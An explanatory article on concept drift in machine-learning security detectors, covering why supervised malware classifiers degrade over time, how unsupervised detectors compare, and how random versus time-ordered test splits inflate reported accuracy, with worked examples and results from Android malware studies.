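# Why supervised classifiers degrade under concept drift, and whether unsupervised methods withstand it better

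## Concept drift and the two kinds of detector

Concept drift is change over time in the data that a machine-learning model receives. A model learns from data collected up to some date and then has to work on later data, which may differ. The problem is serious in computer security, where people use models to detect malicious apps, emails, network traffic or chatbot prompts, because attackers have good reason to make new attacks look different from old ones.

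*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) trained a classifier on a year's worth of apps labelled benign or malicious, then tested it on apps from later months. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of malware it caught and the share of its alarms that were correct, fell from 0.99 at first to 0.76 six months later. The test replayed dated apps in the order a live product would have received them. Over a seven-year period, a classifier that was never updated missed 38% of malware on average. When analysts labelled 200 new apps a month for retraining, the best earlier method missed 14% and the paper's own method missed 9%.

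Those monthly labels take expert time to produce, which makes detectors that don't need them attractive. The Android model is a *supervised classifier*, which learns from labelled examples to separate benign from malicious. An *unsupervised detector* has no labelled attacks and instead scores how unusual each input is. People often expect unsupervised detectors to cope better with drift because they never depended on knowing what last year's attacks looked like. Whether they do depends on what changes in the data and on what people mean by "unsupervised" and "better".

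### What can change in the data

Write X for an input, such as the list of permissions and system calls in an app, and Y for its correct label, benign or malicious. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of input and label. It splits into parts in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X) = P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

P(X) is how common each input is, whatever its label. P(Y) is the share of each class. P(Y|X), the labelling rule, is the chance that a given input is malicious, and P(X|Y) describes what the members of one class look like. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a standard review, counts any change in P(X,Y) as concept drift. Some papers use a narrower definition. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that predicts students' answers, applies the term only when P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. The broader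 definition suits security better because real changes there seldom affect only one of these distributions.

P(X) can change for harmless reasons. When someone installs new software on an office computer, the machine starts opening files and connections it never opened before, but the correct label for any particular behaviour does not change. *METANOIA* (2025), which describes an intrusion detector for individual computers, gives this as an everyday cause of drift that produces false alarms in detectors built on a model of benign behaviour.

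P(Y) changed for email in November 2008, when two network providers disconnected McColo, a US web host whose customers ran much of the world's spam, and global spam volume fell by up to 93%. Suppose that before the shutdown nine emails in ten were spam, and that some phrase was ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. An email with the phrase then had odds of 90 to 1 of being spam, or about 99%. Cutting the spam by 93% lowers the odds to 6.3 to 1, or 86%, even if spam and legitimate mail each look the same as before. A change in class shares can therefore alter P(Y|X) too, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) explains in general terms. In the real event, the surviving spam probably looked different as well, because the shutdown crippled one huge network of infected computers in particular.

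The labelling rule P(Y|X) can change because somebody redefines the label. Google's *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (2019) gives an example. Until 2018, Google treated click-fraud apps, which fake clicks on advertisements, only as violations of store policy. In 2018 it reclassified them as potentially harmful applications. The share of Google Play installs that counted as harmful rose from 0.02% to 0.04%; without the new rule it would have been 0.017%. A classifier trained on 2017 labels would keep passing click-fraud apps, even though the new rule counts them as harmful. P(Y) changed here along with P(Y|X). *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) points out that a change in any one of these distributions forces a change in at least one other.

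Drift also varies in pace. The McColo shutdown was sudden. Card fraud is an example of more gradual drift. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that over almost seven years, fraud went from mostly stolen cards to a growing mix of stolen cards and "card testing", in which criminals try out card details at high speed. Recurring drift brings an old pattern back. Google disrupted the first two variants of the Chamois malware family, but after an eight-month gap the family reappeared in November 2017. It was not quite the same malware, since three of the five variants known a year later were new. According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), sudden drift is the easiest to detect, while gradual and recurring drift need more elaborate methods. Malware analysts generally can't use the obvious method, watching the error rate, because they lack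 the fresh labels to compute it.

The cause of drift matters as much as its pace, because attackers produce some of it on purpose. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection with language models, cites research showing that malware developers often upload early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and rework the code until nothing flags it. This process selects for malware that evades existing detectors, so the resulting drift is concentrated where those detectors are weak.

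Ordinary drift can do as much damage without any such aim. In *CyberCane* (2026), phishing detectors set to flag 1% of legitimate email flagged 9% to 94% of it when that email changed. By contrast, having a language model rewrite the phishing emails did not lower the share that the detectors caught.

### What each kind of detector learns

A supervised classifier learns an estimate of P(Y|X). It scores how likely each input is to be malicious, and an operator sets the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. The inputs whose scores equal the threshold form the decision boundary. The classifier learns what is malicious only from the labelled examples, so the boundary fits the attacks and benign data of the training period.

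An unsupervised detector models P(X), or P(X) for benign data alone. Its score is high where normal data are rare, and again an operator sets a threshold. The score does not take into account whether the input is malicious, so the method works only to the extent that attacks are unusual and benign inputs are not. Drift can strengthen or weaken either condition. A new attack may stand out even though nobody has labelled anything like it, which is the main appeal of these detectors, but new office software may stand out just as much. A change in the labelling rule alone cannot affect the detector. When Google reclassified click fraud, for example, the apps remained as common and as ordinary-looking as before. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *One or two things we know about concept drift*, call a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift and a change in P(X) "virtual" drift, and note that only virtual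 drift arises in an unsupervised setting.

### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

The word covers three practices that need quite different amounts of human knowledge.

In the strict sense, an unsupervised detector uses no labels and scores each item in a dataset against the rest. Goldstein and Uchida (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data*, reserve the term "unsupervised" for this setup, which does not separate training data from test data. This method relies on attacks being rare. Goldstein and Uchida warn that in network intrusion the suspicious accesses can outnumber the normal ones, and an algorithm that looks for rare points in the raw data will then fail.

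Far more of the security literature uses "unsupervised" for benign-only training, in which the detector learns from data that contain no attacks. Goldstein and Uchida call this semi-supervised, and criticize an earlier study of ten datasets for describing its methods as unsupervised although it had a training phase. Papers still use the term this way. For example, *Fed-DTCN*, a detector for traffic from internet-connected devices, has a "strictly unsupervised benign-only regime", with an alarm threshold set on further benign traffic. This requires no attack labels, but someone has to vouch that the traffic is clean, which amounts to labelling one of the two classes. Under drift, someone has to vouch for the newer traffic too if the detector is to keep up.

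The remaining sense of "unsupervised" is updating a detector without new labels. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) deals with jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. One of its methods is self-training, in which a detector labels new prompts itself and then retrains on those labels. Because the detector was first trained on labelled jailbreaks, it is a supervised classifier, even though it needs no further labelling. If it performs well over time, that is not evidence for scoring inputs by how unusual they are.

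*Detecting Unseen IoT Attacks with Calibrated Dual Evidence Under Low False-Positive Budget* groups detectors by how much information about attacks they use, which may be a more useful way to sort them. The three groups are methods trained on labelled attacks, methods that take a few labels or adapt to new information, and methods without attack labels. The third group would still combine methods that use no labels at all with methods trained only on benign data.

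### Measuring a detector

At a fixed threshold, a detector has a detection rate, which is the share of attacks it flags, and a false positive rate, which is the share of benign inputs it flags. Moving the threshold to improve one rate worsens the other, so researchers often fix the false positive rate at a low value, such as 0.1%, and report the detection rate at that value.

The false positive rate must be low because attacks are usually rare. Stripe puts fraud at roughly one payment in 1,000 and says that its system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. In a million payments, about 1,000 would be fraudulent and about 1,000 legitimate ones would be blocked. Even if the system caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate. If fraud became ten times rarer, that share would rise to about ten in eleven, but the detection rate and the false positive rate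 could stay the same because a change in P(Y) alone doesn't alter either of them.

ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign input. A perfect ranking gives 100%, guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means the detector tends to rank benign inputs above attacks. ROC-AUC is useful for comparing detectors whose scores are on different scales, but it can stay constant under drift. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking and ROC-AUC stay the same, but a threshold fixed at launch now flags many more inputs.

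*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a supervised classifier was trained on three months of Windows files and then tested on each later month. ROC-AUC never fell below 99.86%, but the threshold meant to give a false positive rate of 0.1% gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The classifier caught 70–96% of it, compared with 97–99% of malware from known families.

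Over longer periods, the ranking itself can get much worse, and the classifier can instead miss more malware while raising fewer false alarms. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on Android apps from 2013 and 2014. The one based on LightGBM, a widely used decision-tree method, missed 1.7% of malware from that period and 64% of malware from 2018 to 2025. Its ROC-AUC dropped from 99.6% to 78.0%. Its false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so an operator who tracked only false alarms would have thought the detector was improving.

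### Losing less and being more accurate

The case for unsupervised detectors is usually stated loosely. *IM-ZDD*, a paper on attacks against connected vehicles, states that anomaly-based methods have an "inherent adaptability to unknown patterns". *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) states that machine-learning systems can detect unknown attacks, "especially with unsupervised techniques". Such claims could mean that unsupervised detectors lose less accuracy as the data change, or that they are more accurate than supervised detectors once the data have changed. Both ideas appear in *AI-Driven Intrusion Detection for Vehicular Networks*, a survey that reports unsupervised models to be effective against zero-day attacks (attacks not known beforehand) but sometimes less accurate because of false positives.

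An invented example shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose a supervised classifier's ROC-AUC falls from 98% at launch to 88% a year later, while an unsupervised detector's falls from 75% to 73%. The claim about smaller losses is true, since the unsupervised detector lost two points and the supervised classifier ten, but the claim about accuracy is false. Given a random attack and a random benign input from the later data, the supervised classifier puts them in the wrong order 12% of the time and the unsupervised detector 27% of the time.

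A detector can easily show a small loss if its accuracy is low to begin with. A coin toss, for example, scores 50% every year and so loses nothing. But the supervised classifier's lead may not last. If each detector kept losing points at its current rate, after three years the supervised classifier would be at 68% and the unsupervised detector at 69%, so which is more accurate can depend on how long the operator goes without retraining.

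## How a fixed decision boundary fails when the data change

A supervised classifier gets worse under drift because its decision boundary stays fixed after training while the inputs shift. Only some shifts move inputs across the boundary, so how much worse the classifier gets depends on where training placed the boundary.

### Where training puts the boundary

Drebin, an Android malware detector from 2014 that researchers still use as a baseline, makes the process easy to follow. It turns each app into a long list of ones and zeros, which record whether the app contains particular permissions, system calls, web addresses and so on. Every such feature has a weight, and an app's score is the sum of the weights of the features it contains, plus a constant:

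$$f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$$

Drebin flags an app as malware if its score f(x) is zero or higher. Training adjusts the weights to keep the penalty max(0, 1 − y f(x)) small, where the label y is +1 for a malicious app and −1 for a benign one. A malicious app has a penalty of 0 if its score is 3, 0.6 if its score is 0.4, and 3 if its score is −2.

Only apps near the boundary or on the wrong side of it add to the training loss, so only they affect the boundary's position. Training therefore places the boundary where the two classes met in the training data. The boundary also extends into regions with no training apps, because the formula has to give every possible app a score. In those regions, no training app can correct the boundary, and its position is a by-product of the formula. A decision-tree model trained on the same apps would extend its boundary differently, and the data would give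 no reason to prefer either version.

A fixed decision boundary can give haphazard results when the data change. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) trained several classifiers, each on benign apps plus a single malware family (a group of related malicious programs), and tested them on apps from other months. The classifier trained on the Revmob family caught all the later Revmob apps but none from the Dnotua or Kuguo families. The one trained on Dowgin caught 1% of Dnotua but 94% of Kuguo, the best result for that family. The one trained on early Kuguo apps caught only 37% of later Kuguo apps.

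### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number. Benign inputs follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Attacks follow N(4,1), and the two are equally common. Their density curves cross at 2, so a classifier that flags everything above 2 makes the fewest errors. It misses 2.3% of attacks and falsely flags 2.3% of benign inputs. The table gives the error rates when the threshold stays at 2 but one property of the data changes.

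| Change after training | Attacks missed | Benign inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Attacks move to N(2,1) | 50% | 2.3% |
| A new attack type appears at N(−4,1) | Almost all of the new type | 2.3% |
| Benign data move to N(1.5,1) | 2.3% | 31% |
| Benign data move to N(−2,1) | 2.3% | 0.003% |

When attacks move to N(2,1), the average of the two error rates rises from 2.3% to 26%. Retraining on new labels would lower the threshold to 1, where both rates are 16%. More than half of the added error would remain, because the classes now overlap more and no threshold can separate them as well as before.

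In *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022), Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues observed this kind of movement in real malware. They trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on each month of the next two years. The mean score of benign apps hardly changed, but that of malware fell steadily and was below zero after ten months. The detection rate dropped from 76% at the start to 29% in the sixteenth month.

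The new attack type at N(−4,1) is worse, because its scores lie on the opposite side of the benign data from the threshold. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch it would also flag nearly every benign input. ROC-AUC for these attacks is 0.2%, which means the classifier almost always scores an attack below a benign input. A flexible model could learn a second boundary near −2, but only from labelled examples of the new attack.

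Much of the drift in malware seems to come from something other than minimal changes that cross a classifier's decision boundary, even though malware writers can test their code on existing detectors and such changes would be the easiest to make. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier for Windows files on slightly modified malware. This made the classifier more robust to such modifications but was not a good predictor of future malware in general. Generative models that had learned how malware families changed in the past did better. They raised the detection rate by up to 10% in some tests on the antivirus company Avast's own files, though the gain on a public dataset was minor.

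### Confident errors far from the training data

One might hope that a classifier would at least be unsure about an input unlike anything in its training data. The example shows why it often isn't. With equal class shares, the log-odds that an input is malicious equal the logarithm of the ratio between the attack density and the benign density at that point. For N(4,1) and N(0,1) this works out to a straight line:

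$$\ln\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid x)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x)} = 4x - 8$$

At x = 2, the log-odds are zero, so the classifier assigns a 50% probability that the input is malicious. At x = −4, in the middle of the new attack type, the log-odds are −24, and the probability falls to about one in 26 billion.

Hardly any training data support that figure, because only about one benign input in 30,000 lies below −4. The classifier is still confident because an input at −4 is far less likely under the attack distribution, N(4,1), than under the benign one, and the probability depends only on the ratio of the two densities, not on how rare the input is overall. At x = −10 the classifier would be even more certain, with log-odds of −48, although the input is even less like the training data.

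The probability was correct for the training distribution but became wrong when attacks started to appear where there had been none. The classifier's output could not show this change.

Many neural networks have the same property. Networks built from rectified linear units, a very common component that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, compute a piecewise linear function. An input that moves far enough from the training data in a given direction stays within one linear piece, where the score normally keeps rising or falling in proportion to distance. This drives the probability towards 0 or 1. By contrast, a decision tree's scores stop changing beyond the outermost split, so a remote input gets the same score as the nearest outer region, but that score may still indicate high confidence.

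An operator who sends analysts only the inputs to which the classifier assigns probabilities near 50% would catch some of the attacks that had drifted to N(2,1), but none of those at N(−4,1).

Drebin records each feature as one or zero, so an app cannot have an extreme value on any one feature. It can still be new in another way, by containing something that no training app contained. Drebin has no feature for that content and ignores it. The score then depends only on the app's familiar features, and an app with few known signs of malware may look benign because its malicious parts are new.

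### Features that lose their predictive value

An obvious remedy is to add new features as they appear. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is It Overkill?*, tested whether that helps, using about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021. They chose 20,000 features from the first three months and trained a small neural network. Without retraining, its F1 score declined over the following years. They then retrained it every month on labelled apps from the previous three months. One version kept the original features, and another used a newly chosen set of 20,000.

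The two retrained versions performed almost equally well, and in later years the one with the old features did slightly better, even though the number of features that had ever appeared in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. By the end of 2021, only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 features still occurred in any app, but these were enough to match the version with updated features. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in Windows files over two years. The pattern held when the retraining labels were correct, but updating the features did help when a detector produced its own, less accurate labels.

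Old features can remain useful for years if someone keeps correcting their weights. The Dnotua family, for example, was absent from the first six months of the data that Chow and colleagues studied but later became one of the two main causes of the classifier's decline. A system call that starts a background service occurs in 88% of Dnotua apps and 6% of benign ones. The original classifier already used this feature but gave it an average weight of only 0.6 in the Dnotua apps it missed. Adding apps from the test month to the training data raised that average to 34.

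Angioni and colleagues worked out which weights do the most harm. If the share of malware that contains feature j changes at a rate m_j, the mean malware score of a linear classifier changes at the rate

$$\sum_j w_j m_j$$

Each product w_j m_j is one feature's contribution. Most of the decline came from roughly 100 of Drebin's 465,608 features. Some, such as the web addresses of Google and YouTube's embedded player, had negative weights, so they counted as signs of a benign app, but they were becoming more common in malware. Others had positive weights but were disappearing from malware, such as calls to an old encryption method, DES.

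Angioni and colleagues suggest that malware authors added or removed these features to avoid detection. That may be right, but the addresses of Google and YouTube would also spread if malware authors copied more code from popular apps. Either way, the calculation used trends within the 2014 training data, so some warning signs were present before the classifier was applied to any later apps.

Standard training does not account for such trends because it pools all the apps and minimizes the average penalty. A feature that worked very well for a few months can therefore get as much weight as one that worked moderately well all year. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, measured how well a feature separates the classes by the difference between the share of malicious apps and the share of benign apps that contain it. The ten features with the largest differences in 2014 kept fairly stable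 differences up to 2021. A neural network trained on the 2014 apps still got steadily worse, because its predictions depended most on less stable features.

The 2014 version of the Airpush adware family used a timer to push notifications every 24 hours. After Android 8.0 restricted background activity, a later version kept the phone awake by a different mechanism. Both versions downloaded advertisements over an ordinary web connection. A classifier that relied on the timer would miss the later version, while one that relied on the web connection would struggle to distinguish Airpush from the many benign apps that also use one. A feature has to be both stable and distinctive to remain useful. Zheng and colleagues therefore split the training data by date and train the classifier to use patterns that hold in every period. They report that this slows its decline.

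Removing unstable features can make a classifier worse. *Data Drift in Android Malware Detection* (Minnei, Eddoubi and colleagues, 2024) compared apps from early 2020 with apps from the previous three years. About 60% of the names developers gave their apps' screens were new, but none of the system calls that Drebin tracks were. Yet a classifier trained without the developer-chosen names of screens and other components caught less malware in every later quarter. Malware authors reuse old code, including the names in it, so a name can help detect malware now even if it will be useless in three years.

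Angioni and colleagues capped the weights of the 100 most harmful features instead of removing them. With a tight cap, the detection rate started below 70%, compared with 76% for ordinary Drebin. It then mostly stayed between 50% and 60%, though it fell to 36% near the end of the two years. The cap lowered detection at launch but reduced the later loss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how soon the operator can retrain the classifier.

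### Thresholds and class shares that go out of date

A fixed boundary can also produce too many false positives even when the classifier still ranks inputs well. If benign scores follow N(0,1), a threshold chosen to give a false positive rate of 0.1% is 3.09. If the mean benign score later rises by half a standard deviation, the false positive rate becomes 0.48%, nearly five times the target. A rise of a full standard deviation makes it 1.8%.

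Strict thresholds are especially sensitive to such shifts. At a looser threshold of 2, the same half-point rise only triples the rate, from 2.3% to 6.7%. The Windows classifier described earlier overshot its 0.1% target in at least two months. If its benign scores were normally distributed, shifts of only about 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations would have produced those overshoots. A strict threshold is also hard to set accurately, because in a sample of 10,000 benign inputs, only about ten determine where the top 0.1% starts.

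When benign data move away from the attacks, no one complains, but a fixed threshold misses attacks that a lower one would catch. With attacks at N(4,1), a threshold of 3.09 catches 82% of them. If benign data move to N(−2,1), the operator could lower the threshold to 1.09, which would catch 99.8% of attacks and keep the false positive rate at 0.1%. Leaving the threshold at 3.09 produces fewer false alarms than planned but still misses 18% of attacks.

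As with Stripe's payments, a fall in the share of attacks makes alarms less reliable even if the inputs within each class don't change. Suppose a detector flags 95% of attacks and 1% of benign inputs, and attacks make up 10% of inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 950 of the 1,000 attacks and 90 of the 9,000 benign inputs. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 950 out of 1,040, or 91%. If attacks fall to 1% of inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 99 of the 9,900 benign inputs, and its precision falls to 49%.

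The best boundary moves as well. If attacks are a share π of inputs in the one-dimensional example, the threshold with the fewest total errors is

$$2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

When attacks are half of all inputs, this gives a threshold of 2. When they are 1%, the threshold rises to 3.15, and the classifier falsely flags only 0.08% of benign inputs but misses 20% of attacks. Few security teams would want this, because a missed attack usually does more harm than a false alarm. They might reasonably leave the threshold at 2 and accept the lower precision.

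### Drift that leaves the boundary unharmed

A large change in the data can be harmless. For a linear classifier like Drebin, if the average features of a class change by Δ, the average score changes by w·Δ, the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its weight. Changes in features with zero weight don't affect any score. Changes in weighted features can cancel out, and movement away from the boundary lowers the error rate. But a small shift in a few heavily weighted features can greatly increase errors. Hinder and colleagues describe the connection between a model's losses and drift in the labelling rule as "rather vague" because it depends heavily on the type of model. Theory can put an upper limit on the error from a given amount of drift, but the actual error may be far lower.

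This helps explain some apparently conflicting findings about benign apps. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared apps from each year up to 2025 with apps from 2013 and found that benign apps had changed more than malware. But Chow and colleagues, using data from 2014 to 2018, found that training a classifier on newer benign apps made little difference to its performance. And when Haque and colleagues tested a LightGBM classifier on apps up to 2025, its false positive rate fell.

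Benign apps may well have changed a great deal without moving towards the malicious side of the boundary. But the feature sets also differ, because the LightGBM classifier did not use the features that shifted most in *McNdroid*, which describe how apps' internal functions call one another. Benign drift can also cause false alarms, as it did for the phishing detectors in *CyberCane*.

A fixed boundary still catches new attacks that fall on its malicious side, as most Kuguo apps did for the classifier trained on Dowgin. It also catches returning attacks that it caught before, which a classifier retrained only on recent months might miss. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond the TESSERACT* that their industry partners still see old malware circulating years after it first appeared.

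How often this happens depends partly on how researchers collect their data. The same paper compares two Android datasets covering 2014 to 2018. New malware families steadily replaced those from the first year in one dataset, but the other showed no clear trend. All five detectors tested scored higher on the second dataset.

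## Random and time-ordered test splits, and how far their results differ

Researchers measure a classifier's accuracy by testing it on labelled data held back from training. They usually choose the test data with a random split, which ignores dates. In ten-fold cross-validation, the most common form, they randomly divide the data into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat this until each part has been the test set once. If the data are apps from 2014 to 2016, a classifier tested on an app from March 2014 will already have been trained on apps from 2015 and 2016. In a time-ordered split, every test item is newer than every training item, as in real use. The same type of classifier, tested on the same collection of apps, can get an F1 score above 0.8 with a random split and near 0.3 with a time-ordered one.

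### How a random split inflates scores

Malware comes in families, and a random split nearly always puts some members of each family into the training data. If a tenth of the apps are held out for testing, a test app from a family of three has at least one close relative in the training data about 99% of the time. For a test app from a family of ten, the chance of having no relative there is about one in a billion. A detector in real use doesn't have this help, because it must classify the first members of a new family before anyone has labelled one. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) name this in *TESSERACT* as a main reason cross-validation overstates the accuracy of malware classifiers.

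Some test items are copies or near copies of training items. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examined ten datasets that turn programs into images, mostly by drawing each byte as a shade of grey. In the published split of MaleVis, one of the ten, 50.6% of the test images had an exact or near duplicate in the training set.

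The usual precaution is to remove files with identical hashes, which are fingerprints of a file's exact contents. But two apps that differ only in a version string have different hashes and can still produce the same image. MalNet-Tiny, a set of Android apps, contains no repeated hashes, yet 14.9% of its test images match a training image pixel for pixel.

When Larson and Leach kept near-duplicates on the same side of a random split, accuracy dropped by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five of the seven datasets they retrained on and hardly changed on the other two. A high share of duplicates doesn't always inflate the score. In Malimg, one of the two datasets where accuracy hardly changed, about a third of test images had a near-duplicate in training, but accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.1% because the classifier recognized nearly all the other images too.

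Sensor data have a similar problem. Successive readings from a factory or power plant are nearly identical, and an attack lasts for a continuous stretch of time. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, criticizes the common practice of shuffling individual records. Shuffling can put some moments of an attack in the training set and the moments between them in the test set.

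Knowledge of the future can also enter through the features, even if the split respects dates. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for finding leaks between training and test data, counts this as a subtle form of looking ahead. For example, Haque and colleagues built the feature list for the Android dataset LAMDA from apps of every year from 2013 to 2025 and kept the 4,561 features that varied enough. A classifier trained only on 2013 and 2014 therefore uses features chosen partly from later apps. This may inflate the classifier's results, but it could also hurt them, since the selection may have removed features that were useful only in the early years. Kamol and colleagues avoided the problem in a similar dataset, McNdroid, by building the list from 2013 training apps alone.

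### TESSERACT's three constraints

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three constraints for a realistic test and released software, also called TESSERACT, that enforces them. The most obvious is that training must come before testing:

$$\text{time}(s_i) < \text{time}(s_j)$$

for every training item $s_i$ and every test item $s_j$.

Benign and malicious items must also come from the same periods. If all the benign apps date from 2016 and all the malware from 2013, a function that Android introduced in 2015 would look like a reliable sign of a benign app, because the malware is too old to contain it. The classifier would learn to tell old apps from new ones and would score well on any test set with the same mismatch.

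The remaining constraint is that the share of attacks in the test set should be close to the share in real use. For Android, Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates between 6% and 18.8% and chose 10%. This constraint doesn't apply to the training data, because an operator can train on any mixture that works.

An unrealistic share of malware in the test set can hide drift. MaMaDroid is an Android classifier that models how an app's functions call one another. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained it on 2014 apps and tested it on later ones, its F1 score was 0.32 with 10% malware in both the training and test sets, and 0.96 with 90% malware in both. The higher score is little evidence that the classifier works, because a detector that flags every app in a test set that is 90% malware has a precision of 90% and a detection rate of 100%, which gives an F1 score of 0.95.

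### Area under time

A time-ordered test produces a score for each month, and these are awkward to compare across classifiers. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore combine them into one number, the area under time or AUT. If $f_1, \dots, f_N$ are the scores for N successive months, then

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k+f_{k+1}}{2}$$

AUT is the area under the line that joins the monthly scores, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1. For monthly scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the AUT is their mean, 0.70.

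AUT is an average level of performance, although Pendlebury and colleagues present it as a measure of robustness to decay. A detector that scored 0.70 every month would also have an AUT of 0.70, and so would one that improved from 0.5 to 0.9. AUT also depends on the length of the test. Over the first two months of the example, it is 0.85, so two AUT values are comparable only if they cover the same months. Finding out how fast a detector declines still requires the monthly scores.

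### The original experiment and its extension

For their main experiment, Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, of which 10% were malware. They trained MaMaDroid, Drebin and a neural network that uses Drebin's features on the apps from 2014, and tested them on those from the next two years. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison for Drebin and the neural network in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They again trained on 2014 but tested on the next four years. The table gives F1 scores, with 10% malware throughout.

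| Classifier | Apps from | Ten-fold cross-validation | Time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2014–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2014–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Neural network | 2014–2016 | Similar to Drebin | 0.64 |
| Drebin | 2014–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Neural network | 2014–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The original MaMaDroid paper reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 in a cross-validated test with 86% malware. MaMaDroid had the best published scores of the three, but it was the worst by a wide margin in the time-ordered test. It rarely raised false alarms (274 over the two years), but it missed 5,689 malicious apps and caught only about 20% of malware in an average month.

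The neural network looked most robust in the two-year test, and Pendlebury and colleagues suggested that the patterns it learned might stay useful longer than Drebin's weights. In Kan and colleagues' four-year test, Drebin did better. They used a different sample of apps and only 10,000 of Drebin's features, so the longer test period may not fully explain the reversal. Even so, the reversal is a reason to be cautious about general claims about which type of model withstands drift.

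The two versions also differ on the effect of taking benign and malicious apps from different periods. In the original experiment, this mistake raised MaMaDroid's score from 0.32 to 0.65. In the extended one, it lowered Drebin's from 0.47 to 0.30. A score from such a test may therefore be too high or too low.

Android may be an unusually severe case. Kan and colleagues also looked at Windows programs and PDF files and found less pronounced drift there.

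### Newer results on malware

More recent work has found similar gaps in classifying malware by type. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) presents a dataset of Android apps described by which functions call which. Averaged over all the methods tested, accuracy was 74.9% with a random split and 56.4% with a time-ordered one. Macro-F1, which weights rare and common types equally, fell from 15.2 to 5.1 out of 100, so the classifiers were poor at rare types even with the random split.

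Larson and Leach compared random and time-ordered splits on MOTIF, a collection of Windows malware. For the time-ordered split, they trained on programs that first appeared up to January 2020 and tested on 299 later ones. Accuracy at naming the malware family was 20.6%, compared with 45.4% for random splits with the same number of programs per family. The gap of about 25 points arose both because the later malware was different and because the time-ordered split removed most near-duplicates. In a separate test on the same collection, removing near-duplicates from a random split lowered accuracy by 10.5 points. If removing them had the same effect in the time-ordered split, near-duplicates account for a little under half of the gap and the change in the malware accounts for the rest.

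LAMDA and McNdroid cover a much longer period, from 2013 to 2025 except 2015, for which the source archive has too few usable entries. LAMDA contains 1,008,381 Android apps and McNdroid 858,859. Both divide the test data by its distance in time from the training data, a design taken from AnoShift, a benchmark of network traffic. Haque and colleagues trained their LAMDA models on apps from 2013 and 2014, while Kamol and colleagues trained their McNdroid models on apps from 2013 alone. The table gives F1 scores for the four types of model that both groups tested, using features read from the app's files without running it. XGBoost, like LightGBM, combines many decision trees.

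| Model | LAMDA, close to training | LAMDA, 2016–2017 | LAMDA, 2018–2025 | McNdroid, 2014 | McNdroid, 2016–2017 | McNdroid, 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Linear, as in Drebin | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

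All four models lose far more performance by 2016–2017 than afterwards, and the differences between them are small compared with the loss they share. LAMDA's first column is close to a random split because its test apps come from the final month of 2013 and of 2014, so some of them are older than most of the training data.

The averages also obscure a sharp drop between 2016 and 2017. LightGBM's score of 0.59 for 2016–2017 has a standard deviation of 0.28. Since that period contains only two years and repeated training runs probably differed little, the scores must have been roughly 0.87 in 2016 and 0.32 in 2017. By the same reasoning, LightGBM missed about 20% of malware in 2016 and 80% in 2017. Scores partly recovered from 2019 to 2022 and dropped sharply again in 2024. A classifier's performance doesn't decline at a steady rate, and one that has done well for two years may fail in the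 third.

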